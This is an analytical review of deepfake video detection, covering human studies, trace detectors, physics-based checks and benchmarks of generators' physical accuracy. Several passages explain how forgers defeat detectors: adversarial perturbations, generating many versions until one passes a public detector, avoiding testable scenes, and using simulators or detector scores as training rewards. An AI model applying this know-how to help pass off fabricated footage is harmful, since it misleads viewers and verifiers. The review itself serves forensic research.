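In the study by Shykula and colleagues, an estimated 118 student volunteers watched muted five-second clips. They called 52.6% of the generated clips and 24.0% of the genuine clips fake. The researchers describe the first figure as barely above chance, but someone guessing would flag both kinds of clip equally often, so on average the volunteers could see a difference.

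The volunteers could not tell genuine footage from the clips of one generator, LTX 2.3, which can continue a video from a real first frame. They called 25.2% of those clips fake, almost the same share as for genuine footage. Three of the detectors had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on the same clips, so they must have used traces that people don't see. People caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, but eight of the nine detectors had AUCs below 0.5 on them, so they tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real videos.

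A verifier might gain by combining people with software, but AI expertise may help less. Liu and colleagues showed 22 clips to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists, and the specialists did no better, though a modest advantage could easily go undetected with so few specialists and clips.

### How well the case for trace detection holds up

Trace detection has practical advantages that are hard to match with a challenge. It doesn't require the cooperation of the person who made the recording, so it works on a stranger's upload or an interview with someone who has since died. It can run on millions of files, and developers can retrain it when generators change.

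These detectors still needed no cooperation in the experiments. They can also process many videos, since typical entries to the 2020 contest took about 3.6 seconds per video on one graphics card. But more videos also mean more errors. Suppose a platform receives a million videos, 10,000 of them fake, and uses WaveRep at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At the catch rate that Liu and colleagues measured, it would flag 1,410 fakes and 9,900 genuine videos, so only about one flagged video in eight would be fake. That might be good enough for choosing which videos a person should examine, but not for removing them automatically.

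Old fakes can become easier to detect, because a fake published in 2024 stays the same as detectors improve. An archive could therefore rescan its holdings every year. However, the surviving copy may have gone through several platforms, and a better detector cannot recover detail that the encoders have discarded.

The evidence on retraining is mixed but more encouraging than the benchmark scores suggest. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on clips of official statements, using at most 71 fakes, all from one generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. On other kinds of clips, its AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.97 for Grok Imagine and from 0.77 to 0.96 for Veo 3.1, neither of which was in the training data. For Kling 3.0 it stayed at about 0.70. Training on fakes from LTX 2.3 instead lowered the average AUC across generators. Nobody seems able to predict which training set will help.

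By the formula in the previous section, the retrained detector's AUC of 0.97 on the Grok Imagine clips is possible only if TV is at least about 0.75. The generator was therefore still far from matching genuine video, and the original detector failed on these clips because of its training. This assumes that the retrained detector was responding to synthesis and not to an accidental difference between the genuine and generated clips, such as how often each group had been compressed before the researchers collected it.

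*Mind the Rift* (2026) describes a detector tested on seven older generators, each left out of training in turn. On average, it caught 97.9% of the clips from the left-out generator. Liu and colleagues warn that scores this high on clean benchmarks come partly from detectors picking up accidental differences between genuine and generated clips, such as frame rate or file encoding.

Retraining also has to keep up with adaptive attackers. Fatima and colleagues describe work by Neekhara and colleagues, who defeated leading detectors from the 2020 contest without access to the detectors' inner workings. They searched for tiny changes to the image that still fooled the detector after resizing, cropping and added noise. Some of these changes fooled several detectors.

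Even an attacker without such skill can generate many versions of a clip, run each through a public detector and publish one that passes. If the detector has an independent 90% chance of catching each version, this would take ten attempts on average, all made in private before a verifier sees the clip.

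## Experiments on detectors that check the physics of a recording

Physics-based checks should stay useful for longer than checks for the traces left by any one generator, and forensic analysts have applied them to photographs by hand for more than a decade. Since 2025, several research groups have built automatic video detectors and justified each one with a physical law, but most of these detectors measure something else.

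### Shadows, reflections and parallel lines

The shadow test needs little more than a ruler. A point on an object, the matching point on its shadow and the light source lie on one straight line, and a camera without lens distortion keeps that line straight in the picture. Farid explains in *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections* that an analyst can draw a line from each shadow point through the matching object point. In a genuine photo with one light, all the lines meet at the position of the light. Farid (2015) adds in *Photo Forensics* that this position may fall outside the frame and that the shape of the ground makes no difference.

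A photo 1,200 pixels wide and 800 high might show three posts on a sunny pavement. Coordinates are in pixels, measured from the bottom left corner.

| | Top of post | Tip of shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Post A | (400, 600) | (300, 400) |
| Post B | (700, 600) | (750, 400) |
| Post C | (900, 600) | (1050, 400) |

The line for post A is y = 2x − 200, and the line for post B is y = 3400 − 4x. They cross at x = 600, y = 1000, which is 200 pixels above the top of the photo. The line for post C, y = 1800 − 4x/3, passes through the same point, so one sun can account for all three shadows. If a forger pastes in post C from another photo, with its shadow tip at (1000, 400), its line becomes y = 2400 − 2x. That line crosses A's at (650, 1100) and B's at (500, 1400), so no single light can account for all three shadows. The test needs at least three lines, because any two that aren't parallel meet somewhere.

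Small errors in marking the points matter little in this example. If the analyst marks the genuine shadow tip of post C five pixels too far to the right, the line moves by 10 pixels at the height of the sun, whereas the forged line misses the sun by 100 pixels. But nearly parallel lines meet far away, so a slight error can move the crossing point a long way. Farid also advises choosing distinct points, such as the corner of a cube, and correcting lens distortion first.

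Many shadows have no corners to match to points on the object. In *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows*, Kee, O'Brien and Farid (2013) instead searched for one light position that satisfies many loose constraints. O'Brien told Inside Science that they draw a wedge from a shadow point, wide enough to include the whole object, because the true line from that point to the light must lie inside it. If no position lies in every wedge, the shadows cannot all come from one light.

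Parallel lines obey a similar rule. A camera with focal length f places a scene point (X, Y, Z), where Z is its distance in front of the camera, at (fX/Z, fY/Z) in the picture. The image of a straight edge that runs away from the camera in the direction (a, b, c) approaches (fa/c, fb/c). This point doesn't depend on where the edge starts, so all edges with the same direction share a vanishing point, as railway tracks do. The edge of a kitchen counter that runs parallel to the rows of floor tiles must therefore share their vanishing point. The lines that join objects to their reflections in a mirror are also parallel, because they all meet the mirror at a right angle, so they must converge in the picture too.

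In *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, Farid (2022) applied the three tests to DALL·E 2, a text-to-image generator from that year. In each of 25 kitchen scenes, the lines of the floor tiles converged to within a few pixels, but the counter had a different vanishing point. In all 25 pictures of cubes in sunshine, the shadow lines failed to meet. Of 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur and a mirror, 22 had a reflection that obviously didn't belong to the scene. The tests are useful because people are poor at noticing the subtler errors, but these results are for a model that is now several generations old.

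### What the scene has to contain

*Illumination Analysis in Physics-based Image Forensics* (Riess, 2017) reviews a related family of checks that estimate the direction or colour of the light on each object and look for an object whose lighting is inconsistent with the others. Riess writes that physics-based methods in general are robust to compression and shrinking, and that their models are strict enough to support firm conclusions. Their main weaknesses are that they work only on suitable scenes and often need a person to operate them.

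One lighting check estimates the direction of the light from how brightness changes around an object's outline. It needs stretches of outline that are made of one material and face directions spanning about 120 degrees, and Riess and his colleagues regularly failed to find any in real photos. It also assumes that surfaces scatter light evenly, which a synthetic ski suit doesn't do. Hair, make-up and faded jeans have light and dark areas that software can mistake for shading. A flat façade faces in only one direction, so its brightness is little help in locating the light. Another check uses the known shape of faces and needs at least two faces in the picture. Both checks fail if the light is behind the person or if the person stands in the shade, and neither can compare two people lit by different lamps. Checks of the light's colour also have trouble with a room lit by a window and a lamp,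 because a genuine photo of it contains two colours of light.

The shadow-line test is less restrictive because it works on any material, but it needs one dominant light and clear shadows. A forger can avoid it by requesting an overcast scene. DALL·E 2 already drew cubes without shadows when Farid asked for a cloudy day.

### NSG-VD and a law that no video can break

Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Driven Spatiotemporal Modeling for AI-Generated Video Detection*, borrow the continuity equation from fluid mechanics, according to which fluid that leaves one place must arrive in another. In their detector, NSG-VD, the thing that flows is probability. Let p(x, t) be the probability density of frame x at time t in a video, and let v be the velocity at which this density moves through the space of all possible frames. Then:

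∂p/∂t + ∇·(pv) = 0

Zhang and colleagues divide by p and drop a term they assume is small, which leaves v·∇log p ≈ −∂log p/∂t. The gradient ∇log p points in the direction that would make a frame more probable. Dividing ∇log p by −∂log p/∂t gives the normalized spatiotemporal gradient g, for which v·g ≈ 1.

The detector estimates g as s/(s·u + λ), where s is the gradient from a diffusion image generator, u is the change in the pixels between consecutive frames, and λ is a constant that prevents division by zero. The product s·u gives the rate of change.

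A fake video cannot violate the continuity equation because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the equation holds for any probability density that changes over time. Their estimate of g also satisfies the rule automatically. For example, if a two-pixel frame has s = (2, 1) and u = (3, −1), and λ is ignored, then s·u = 5, g = (0.4, 0.2) and u·g = 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. Almost any other numbers, from a genuine video or a fake one, would also give 1. The detector must therefore use something other than violations of conservation. It compares g for the test clip with g for 100 genuine reference clips, using a learned measure of similarity that Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 genuine and 10,000 generated clips.

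Tests of the separate parts of g support the same conclusion. The gradient alone, which contains no information about motion, gave an average AUC of 0.92, against 0.79 for the rate of change alone and 0.96 for the two together. TALL, a detector without any physics, also had 0.96. But NSG-VD caught more fakes at its preset threshold, 88% against 72% for the next best detector, DeMamba. When Zhang and colleagues trained NSG-VD on fakes from another generator, it caught 97%, but the reported accuracy implies that it also flagged about a quarter of the genuine clips.

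The ten test sets came from generators of 2023 and 2024, such as Gen2, Show-1 and the first Sora. In *PIVOT*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later ran NSG-VD on clips from two newer generators, Seedance 2.0 (2026) and Veo 3.1 Fast (2025), and it did no better than guessing. The choice of reference clips may explain part of this failure. In the original experiments, average accuracy fell from 86% to 78% when the reference clips came from a different collection than the real test clips.

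### MotionPhys and the smoothness of paths

A generated video may look smooth from one frame to the next and still contain unrealistic motion over a whole action, such as a footballer's kick. He, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *MotionPhys*, try to detect such errors by tracing the paths of corners and other points across 48 frames spread evenly over the video. For each path, their program calculates the curvature (how sharply the path bends), the angular velocity (how fast its direction turns) and the jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) over stretches of 8, 12 and 24 frames. It condenses the results into 504 numbers, which a classifier made of decision trees, trained on labelled videos, uses to judge whether the video is generated.

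No law of physics limits any of the three quantities in a picture. A tennis ball reverses almost instantly when it hits a racket, and a shaky hand makes every point in the frame jerk. The classifier learns which values are usual in genuine videos, so MotionPhys also relies on a learned statistic, although the quantities have names from mechanics. He and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores depth, contact and interactions between objects, where most of the relevant laws would apply.

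Taking 48 frames from every clip, whatever its length, also creates a possible shortcut. Doubling a clip's length doubles the gaps between the frames, which makes the calculated jerk of the same smooth movement about eight times as large. If the genuine clips in a collection tend to be longer than the fakes, the classifier can learn to separate them by length instead of by physics.

On the GenBuster++ benchmark, MotionPhys caught 72.8% of the fakes and flagged 15.8% of the genuine videos. Its overall accuracy was 78.5%, slightly above the best competitor's 76.6%. He and colleagues then trained it on fakes from a single generator, Open-Sora, and tested it on a range of others. Its average AUC was 0.848, compared with 0.841 for X3D, a general video classifier from 2020 that uses no physics. MotionPhys scored about 0.99 on SEINE, Stable Video Diffusion, VideoCrafter and AnimateDiff, all from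 2023, but only 0.60 on Wan 2.1, from 2025. Wan 2.1 was hard for every detector, although the best reached 0.76. Its successor, Wan 2.2, is among the models that Liu and colleagues used for the benchmark on which trace detectors did badly.

### PIVOT and laws chosen for each event

Zheng and colleagues come closest to testing a physical law. In their system, PIVOT, two general-purpose AI models first describe the clip. Other software then estimates each object's 3D position and speed, and when each sound begins. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 picks about three laws that apply to the event and that these measurements can test, then judges whether the clip obeys them. The system uses the majority verdict from three such judgements.

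A bouncing ball that nobody touches loses energy at every bounce, so its rebounds should get lower and closer together. In one generated clip, the height instead rises from 0.64 to 0.75 metres between the fourth and sixth rebounds, and the time between impacts grows from 533 to 631 milliseconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that judged the same clip directly, classified it as real because the sound matched the bounces and the shadow looked right.

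The measurements can't support much stricter tests, so Zheng and colleagues mostly check order and timing, for example whether each rebound is lower than the last, and don't require gravity to come out at 9.81 m/s². On Earth, a ball that spends 533 milliseconds in the air rises about 0.35 metres, and one that spends 631 milliseconds rises about 0.49. The measuring software reported far greater heights, and either the generator or the software could be at fault.

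To test the system, they gave Seedance 2.0 and Veo 3.1 Fast the first frame of a genuine clip and a description of what happens next, so that each fake had a genuine counterpart. The clips show nine kinds of event, including bouncing balls, dropped coins and carts on ramps. The paper reports accuracy and F1, a score that combines missed fakes and false alarms, and together these imply the following counts:

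| | Genuine clips flagged (of 103) | Seedance 2.0 fakes caught (of 99) | Veo 3.1 Fast fakes caught (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSG-VD | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| D3 | 9 | 38 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5, judging frames directly | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging directly | 64 | 70 | 72 |
| PIVOT | 15 | 54 | 52 |

D3 is inspired by Newtonian mechanics but applies one formula to every video. PIVOT caught more fakes than D3 but raised a few more false alarms. It was the only method in the table to classify at least 70% of clips correctly for both generators, though it still missed close to 45% of fakes.

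PIVOT's verdict comes from a language model that reads a table of measurements, so it could in principle rest on something other than physical laws. But the measurements do seem to matter. In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues replaced the improved software for tracking objects and estimating depth with a cruder version, and accuracy on the Seedance test fell from 70% to 60%.

Results also depended on the event. Accuracy was about 80% for objects sliding or rolling down a slope, which software can follow over many frames, but below 50% for deflating balloons, whose gradual change of shape is hard to measure. For dropped coins, PIVOT detected 13 of 22 Veo clips but 3 of 26 from Seedance. In the Veo clips, the sound of the impact often came before or after the visible contact, whereas the first impact was usually correct in the Seedance clips.

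The experiments used recent generators, but they tested events whose physics is easy to check, such as a bouncing ball, and a fake speech by a politician contains no such event. Checking each clip also took seven calls to AI models and about 160,000 tokens (fragments of words), which is a lot for a platform that receives a million videos.

### Speaker distance and loudness

In a recording of a person talking, one physical relation to check is how loudness falls with distance. Sound from a small source spreads over a sphere, so at distance d a source of power P has an intensity of P/(4πd²). Doubling the distance cuts the intensity to a quarter, which is a drop of about 6 dB, since 10 × log₁₀(1/4) ≈ −6. Someone who walks from one metre to four metres from the microphone in open air should sound about 12 dB quieter. Indoors the drop is smaller because the walls reflect sound back.

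Phones adjust their recording level automatically, which hides the drop in loudness as a speaker moves away. *Physics-Aware Deepfake Detection via Distance-Speech Consistency* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) therefore uses two ratios that these adjustments affect less. One compares speech with background noise, and the other compares sound arriving within the first 50 milliseconds with later echoes. If the noise and late echoes stay constant, both ratios should fall by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. Separate programs estimate the speaker's distance using the picture and isolate the speech from the noise.

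But the detector never checks whether the ratios fall as the distance grows. It sorts short stretches of speech into groups by estimated distance, measures how spread out the ratios are within each group, and averages the results over the groups. Shuffling the groups' distance labels would not change the averages, so a clip in which the voice grew louder as the speaker walked away could receive the same score as a genuine one. One of the measures of spread also relies on the expectation that synthetic speech varies less than real speech, which is a trace of synthesis. A small neural network is trained on 300 videos to combine the numbers.

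The test videos had circulated online and came mostly from the 2024 collection by Chandra and colleagues, so the fakes are at least two years old. On 180 test videos from that collection, the detector's AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.70 and 0.69 for two detectors that compare lip movements with speech. Averaging the detector's score with that of either lip detector raised the AUC to 0.78, so it picks up something they miss. On a second collection, in which most speakers stand or sit still, its AUC was 0.65, but the better lip detector's was 0.78.

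Kim and colleagues stress a third result, from 40 clips of moving speakers that they picked by hand. Their AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.51 and 0.55. With so few clips, half of them fake, the uncertainty range for the 0.74 would be roughly 0.6 to 0.9.

A detector that did enforce the 6 dB rule would have trouble with ordinary television, because a reporter wearing a clip-on microphone sounds equally loud however far she walks from the camera.

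### Cues that stopped working

Researchers have relied on facts about the human body as well as on mechanics and optics, but some of these cues no longer work. In 2018, Yuezun Li, Ming-Ching Chang and Siwei Lyu noticed that people in face-swapped videos hardly ever blinked. An adult at rest blinks about 17 times a minute, but face-swapping models were trained on photos posted online, and few people post photos with their eyes shut. Fakes that blinked appeared soon after the paper was published, because forgers only had to add pictures of closed eyes to the training data.

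Shu Hu, Li and Lyu (2021) compared the highlights on the two corneas of a portrait. Both eyes face the same light sources, so the highlights should match in shape and position. In faces from StyleGAN2, a leading generator at the time, they often didn't, and the comparison reached an AUC of 0.94. The mismatch arose because nothing forced StyleGAN2 to make the two eyes consistent. However, the method assumes a frontal portrait and a distant light source, conditions that many genuine photos don't meet. Newer generators are also much better at relating distant parts of an image, and a forger can copy one highlight into the other eye.

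A pulse in a video does not prove that the face is real. Skin changes colour very slightly with every heartbeat, and software can recover the rhythm from video. FakeCatcher, which Umur Ciftci, Ilke Demir and Lijun Yin presented in 2020, extracts this signal from several parts of the face and trains a classifier on how well the parts agree. It reached 96% accuracy on one collection of fakes and 91.5% on Celeb-DF. But in 2025 a Berlin group that included Clemens Seibold and Peter Eisert made its own high-quality face swaps and found a heartbeat in them, using a pulse-reading method it had checked against electrocardiograms. The heartbeat matched that of the person whose movements drove the swap, because the software had copied small changes in skin tone along with the expressions.

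This rules out the simple test of looking for a missing pulse to expose a fake. It is less of a problem for methods that compare parts of the face. The Berlin group suggested that the pattern of blood flow across the face might still distinguish real from fake.

### Whether physics will outlast traces

A physics check needs no retraining to keep passing genuine recordings, because a ball in unedited footage will bounce lower each time in 2040, as it does now. Trace detectors lack this stability because new phones and codecs change how genuine material looks. Zheng and colleagues add that generators have improved faster in visual realism than in physical accuracy, and benchmarks of generated video show the same gap. Physical evidence may therefore remain useful after visible flaws have gone.

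However, every genuine clip in a generator's training data obeys the laws of physics, so a model that matches the data closely enough will obey them too, even without representing those laws. Farid reached this conclusion about his own methods in 2022, writing that full perspective consistency "may just be a matter of time". The results for blinks, corneas and pulse are consistent with his view.

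The two positions disagree less than they seem to. A law of physics constrains what genuine recordings can look like, but it doesn't determine how often fakes will violate it. Suppose an ideal check never flags a genuine clip. If 30% of a generator's clips visibly break the law, the check catches 30% of them. If the next generator breaks it in only 2% of clips, the same check catches 2%. A violation would still be strong evidence of a fake, but passing would be almost no evidence that a clip is genuine.

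It is unknown how fast that share is falling. PIVOT caught 55% of fakes from Seedance 2.0 and 57% from the older Veo 3.1 Fast, which is no sign of a rapid decline. But two generators from different companies are weak evidence of a trend, and Zheng and colleagues list a test across successive generations of generators as future work. MotionPhys's scores dropped steeply from the 2023 generators to Wan 2.1, but they are based on a learned statistic, so the drop is little evidence of how long a check of an actual physical law would keep working.

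Better measurement could also make these checks harder to fool. A generator only has to obey a law as precisely as the verifier can measure, and at present that often means only making each bounce lower than the one before. A stricter check would test whether the height of each rebound is proportional to the square of the time the ball spends in the air. If the time falls to 80% of its previous value, the height must fall to 64%. This relationship holds at any scale and playback speed, so a genuine slow-motion clip would not cause a false alarm, whereas it would in a check that expected an acceleration of 9.81 m/s².

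A verifier can test only the events that a finished recording contains, however precise the measurements are. An adaptive attacker can leave out things that the verifier could test, such as mirrors, hard shadows and bouncing balls. On a live call, the verifier can create an event to test, for instance by changing the light on the caller's face.

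## Measurements of how well video generators obey physics

When a physics-based detector misses a fake, either the clip obeyed the physical law being checked or the software failed to measure the violation. Benchmarks of video generators separate these explanations better, because their designers choose scenes in which a violation would be easy to measure, then score the clips that many generators produce. These scores are the most direct evidence of how long physics-based checks can keep working.

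### Forty experiments with known answers

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight video generators on 40 small experiments from mechanics, optics, fluids, melting, magnetism and surface tension. For each experiment, an image generator drew the opening frame and a written prompt described what should happen next. Each video generator made four clips per experiment, for a total of 1,280.

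Nobody knows how many pixels make a metre in a generated clip, or how much time should pass between frames, so Gao and colleagues test ratios in which both units cancel. A ball launched from the ground at 45 degrees has equal upward and horizontal speeds, u. Gravity g stops its rise after a time u/g, at a height H = u²/2g, and it lands after twice that time, at a distance R = 2u²/g. Without air resistance, H/R is 1/4 whatever the speed, the strength of gravity or the scale of the picture. Another ratio comes from a ball dropped from rest, which falls a distance proportional to the square of the time. After one, two and three equal intervals it has fallen 1, 4 and 9 units, so it covers 1, 3 and 5 units in the successive intervals.

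Software tracks the objects, measures the ratio and converts the error e into a score of 1/(1 + |e|/a), where a is a tolerance that Gao and colleagues chose for each measure. For the 45-degree throw, a is 0.1, so a ball with H/R = 0.35 scores one half on that measure. The physics score is the average over an experiment's measures, multiplied by 100. A vision-language model also rates from 0 to 100 whether the clip steadily shows the required objects and events. The final score is 15% of this rating plus 85% of the physics score, but the physics score counts as zero if the rating is below 80. A clip with a rating of 100 and entirely wrong physics therefore scores 15.

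Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance released in July 2026, had the highest average, 57.76 out of 100. MiniMax H3 had 54.89 and Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Super 42.46, while CogVideoX1.5-5B came last with 18.81. The averages hide large differences between experiments:

| Experiment | What should happen | Seedance 2.5 | Range over the eight generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected tubes of liquid | Both levels end up equal | 97.0 | 93.1–99.0 |
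| Laser on a mirror | The beam leaves at the angle at which it arrived | 96.2 | 0–96.2 |
| Bouncing ball | Rebound heights and times shrink together | 90.8 | 0–90.8 |
| Two pendulums, different small swings | Equal periods | 82.6 | 21.9–82.6 |
| Free fall | Distances of 1, 3 and 5 units | 29.5 | 18.0–34.5 |
| 45-degree throw | H/R = 1/4 | 29.1 | 0–39.0 |
| Collision of equal balls | Momentum stays the same | 25.4 | 5.0–26.1 |
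| Melting ice with a stone inside | The water level falls | 15.0 | 0–15.0 |

The free-fall average over all eight generators is 26.61, most of which is the reward for steadiness, and the physics score alone averages 13.88. A ball that fell at constant speed would score 12 on the measure that compares distances, so the generators' falling balls were about as far from the law of free fall as one that never accelerated. In a 2026 paper that Gao and colleagues cite, Thozhiyoor and colleagues also found that objects in generated videos fall as if gravity were weaker than on Earth. But some of the shortfall may come from tracking errors, because the other free-fall measure uses changes in speed between intervals, which are sensitive to small errors in locating the ball.

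The bouncing ball results are worse for verifiers. Gao and colleagues used a stricter check, comparing rebound height with time in the air, and four of the eight generators scored between 83 and 91. Their scoring allows mismatches of several per cent, so a more precise measurement might still find errors, but a crude version of the check would pass many clips from these generators.

All eight generators had a physics score of zero for floating ice that melts with a stone inside it. The water level should fall, because a stone of 100 grams and 40 millilitres makes the ice displace an extra 100 millilitres while it floats, but displaces only 40 once it lies on the bottom. A zero doesn't always show a measured violation, since it can also mean that the ice never melted or that the software could not detect a change in the level. With plain ice, the level should stay the same, because floating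 ice displaces its own weight of water and the meltwater exactly fills that space. Seedance scored 95.6 on this test, and no other generator scored more than 15.

### How far to trust these scores

To check their software, Gao and colleagues animated 480 clips directly from the equations, using simple two-dimensional graphics. The clips had an average physics score of 97.5, so correct motion scores highly when the picture is clean.

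That check doesn't show whether wrong motion scores low, and in some experiments wrong motion scores high. In the connected-tubes experiment, a clip still scores 95 on the main measure when the final gap between the two levels is as large as 5% of the frame's height. A person would accept only a far smaller gap as level, so the near-perfect results are weaker evidence of correct physics than they seem. Similarly, water expands by about 9% when it freezes, but the tolerance is so wide that a steady clip in which it froze without expanding would have a final score of about 96.5, higher than the best generator's 96.2.

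Gao and colleagues also compared their scores with people's judgements. For each of 160 pairs of clips from the same experiment, annotators chose the more physically correct clip or called a tie. The software agreed with the majority on 53.1% of pairs, and a vision-language model that judged the clips directly agreed on 45.6%. Two annotators agreed with each other on 58.5%. Random guessing among the three answers would agree about a third of the time, so the software measures something that people also notice. But because the annotators often disagreed, their judgements are a weak standard for testing quantitative laws.

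The comparison covers eight video generators, none of them from Google or OpenAI. Seedance scored best of the eight, but its score can't show what the strongest generator of late 2026 gets wrong.

### Earlier tests and scores by release date

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduces Physics-IQ, a benchmark based on 66 real experiments, such as a line of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, each filmed twice from three angles. A generator receives either the first three seconds of a recording or a single frame and has to produce the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated clip matches the real continuation in where, when and how much things move, and in its pixels. A score of 100 means that the generated clip matches the recording as well as a second take of the same experiment does.

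The best of the first eight systems scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its clips looked the most realistic. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly picked out the generated clip from a pair only 55.6% of the time for Sora, compared with 86.9% for the easiest generator to detect. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores. With only eight systems, a correlation would have had to be about 0.7 or more to be significant, so a moderate link is still possible. Sora also lost points for inserting cuts between camera positions, which is a failure to follow instructions rather than a physics error.

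*VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested video generators with prompts about 197 actions, such as juggling or throwing a javelin. Three people rated each clip on a five-point scale for how well it followed the prompt and for physical plausibility. The main score is the share of clips that averaged at least 4 on both. Wan 2.1 had the highest, 32.6%, and scored 21.9% on a harder subset. The judges saw violations of the conservation of mass and momentum in about 40% of the cases where those laws applied, but violations of the laws of reflection and buoyancy in under 20%.

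Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the first of these benchmarks in *Physics-IQ Verified*. Of its 198 test videos, 69 had unclear prompts, and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After they corrected the faults and changed the scoring, the new ranking of six generators agreed only moderately with the old one (rank correlation 0.46). *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) lists results on the corrected version for newer generators. The Physics-IQ columns below cover generation from a single image, and dashes mark results that these papers do not report.

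| Generator | Release | VideoPhy-2 (% of clips) | Physics-IQ, original | Physics-IQ Verified | Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Video Diffusion | 2023 | – | 14.8 | – | – |
| Runway Gen 3 | 2024 | – | 22.8 | – | – |
| CogVideoX-5B | 2024 | 25.0 | – | 31.8 | 18.8 (version 1.5) |
| Sora | 2024 | 23.3 | 10.0 | – | – |
| Wan 2.1 | 2025 | 32.6 | – | – | – |
| Wan 2.2 | 2025 | – | 35.4 | 32.2 | 35.7 |
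| Sora 2 | 2025 | – | 42.8, later 12.7 | 26.5 | – |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 2025 | – | 29.7 | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 2026 | – | – | 42.7 | 42.5 |
| MiniMax H3 | 2026 | – | – | 39.8 | 54.9 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 2026 | – | – | – | 57.8 |

The best generators of 2026 score higher than those of 2024 on both tests that include generators from both years. The improvement is fairly clear, but the table isn't a reliable guide to how fast it happened. Rankings vary between tests, with Cosmos 3 Super ahead of MiniMax H3 on Physics-IQ Verified but well behind it on the Last Exam. Scores also depend on how prompts are worded. Cosmos 3 Nano, a smaller version of Cosmos 3 Super, scored 30.2 on the verified test with ordinary prompts and 37.3 after a language model rewrote them in the format Nvidia recommends. This seven-point difference is about two thirds of the gap between CogVideoX-5B and Cosmos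 3 Super.

A generator that runs on its owner's servers can also change while keeping the same name. Rädsch and colleagues had one set of Sora 2 clips from October 2025 that scored 42.8 on the original test. In April 2026, the same prompts produced an average of 12.7, and better prompts raised it to 25.3. They don't know what changed, but a Sora 2 score recorded at release would not have been reproducible six months later.

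Extrapolating from these scores gives unreliable forecasts. On the leaderboard of Google DeepMind's *Physics-IQ*, the best score from video input rose from 29.5 in February 2025 to 62.6 in October, and a straight line through those points reaches 100 in August 2026. That date has passed without anything close to a perfect score. In the table for the verified test, the best score rose from 31.8 for CogVideoX-5B in August 2024 to 42.7 for Cosmos 3 Super in June 2026, and a straight line through those points reaches 100 in the mid-2030s. That forecast is no better founded, because it compares generators run with different kinds of prompt.

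A generated ball may roll a little further than the ball in the recording and lose points without breaking any physical law, so a score of 100 is not the right target. Real experiments also vary, and Motamed and colleagues found that two takes of the same experiment overlapped by only 0.535, on a scale from 0 to 1, in where and when movement occurred. A verifier would want to know what share of a generator's clips break a given law by enough to detect. Estimating how fast that share falls would require testing each generator in the month of its release, on the same scenes and with the same tolerance.

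### How a check becomes a training target

If a physics-based check returns a score, a forger can generate several clips and keep the one that scores best, as with a trace detector. On the Physics-IQ leaderboard, the generator Magi-1 scored 30.2 from a single image, and 36.9 when V-JEPA 2, a network that Meta trained to predict how videos continue, selected the best of several attempts. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* describes a way to choose a clip before all the candidates are finished. In one setting, the system ran ten candidates for 10 of 35 steps and completed only the most promising, which cut the computation by 64%.

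Developers can also use the check during training. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025) do this with NewtonRewards, a system described in *What about gravity in video generation?* After the generator produces a clip, a separate program estimates velocity from optical flow, the apparent movement of each point between frames. If an object accelerates steadily, its velocity changes by the same amount at every step. Velocities of 2, 4, 6 and 8 pixels per frame fit this rule, but 2, 4, 5 and 8 don't. The size of the mismatch becomes a penalty, and because the calculation is differentiable, training can adjust the generator's weights in the direction that reduces it. An empty clip would also satisfy the rule because nothing in it moves, so a second reward uses visual features to check that the object's mass appears to stay the same.

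The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) divides the sources of such rewards into measurable proxies for physical quantities, learned models of plausibility, evaluations in a network's internal representation, and tests of geometric consistency. A forger could also use almost any of the detectors as a source of reward, provided that the detector's score is available.

A developer can also improve a video generator's physics without a reward. In the Physical Registry, the generator has a few extra slots that start with another network's forecast of how the scene will evolve, and training pushes them towards what really happened. On the verified benchmark, this raised Wan 2.2's score from 32.2 to 38.4 and Cosmos 3 Nano's from 37.3 to 43.6, slightly above that of Cosmos 3 Super, which is four times as large. The training data for these runs excluded the benchmark's videos. In another test,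 the gain was larger, from 41.3 to 51.2, but training used the centre camera's view of the same 66 experiments that the test showed from the left and right, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar scenes.

Developers want to remove physical errors so that they can use video generators to train robots and other agents. A robot that practises in a world with the wrong gravity learns the wrong movements. Forgers therefore benefit from these improvements without paying for them. Visible traces such as blending edges also shrink as generators improve, but few developers outside face-swapping have a reason to work on them specifically.

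A reward for constant acceleration is right for a ball in the air but wrong at the moment the ball hits the floor, so the reward helps only where the developer applies the right law. Its measurements are also approximate, and a verifier with better tracking could find errors too small to affect the reward. Ten months after NewtonRewards was published, none of the eight generators that Gao and colleagues tested scored above 35 on free fall. Either their developers had not used such rewards or the training had not carried over to a plain falling ball.

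### Letting a simulator compute the motion

A forger can avoid many physics errors by first using a simulator, such as a game engine, to calculate where each object goes. The video generator then draws realistic surfaces, light and background around the planned motion. Gao and colleagues list several such systems for rigid objects, bendable materials and flowing substances. PhysCtrl, a related system, generates three-dimensional trajectories and uses them to guide the video.

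This removes whole classes of error. A simulated ball loses energy at each bounce because the program subtracts it, and the ratio of height to range is 1/4 because the program integrates the equation of motion. If a graphics program also places a single lamp in the scene and casts the shadows, the lines from shadow to object will meet at that lamp. The 480 clips that Gao and colleagues animated to test their software demonstrate the first half of the method. They obeyed the laws almost perfectly, and only their diagram-like appearance would keep viewers from mistaking them for real footage.

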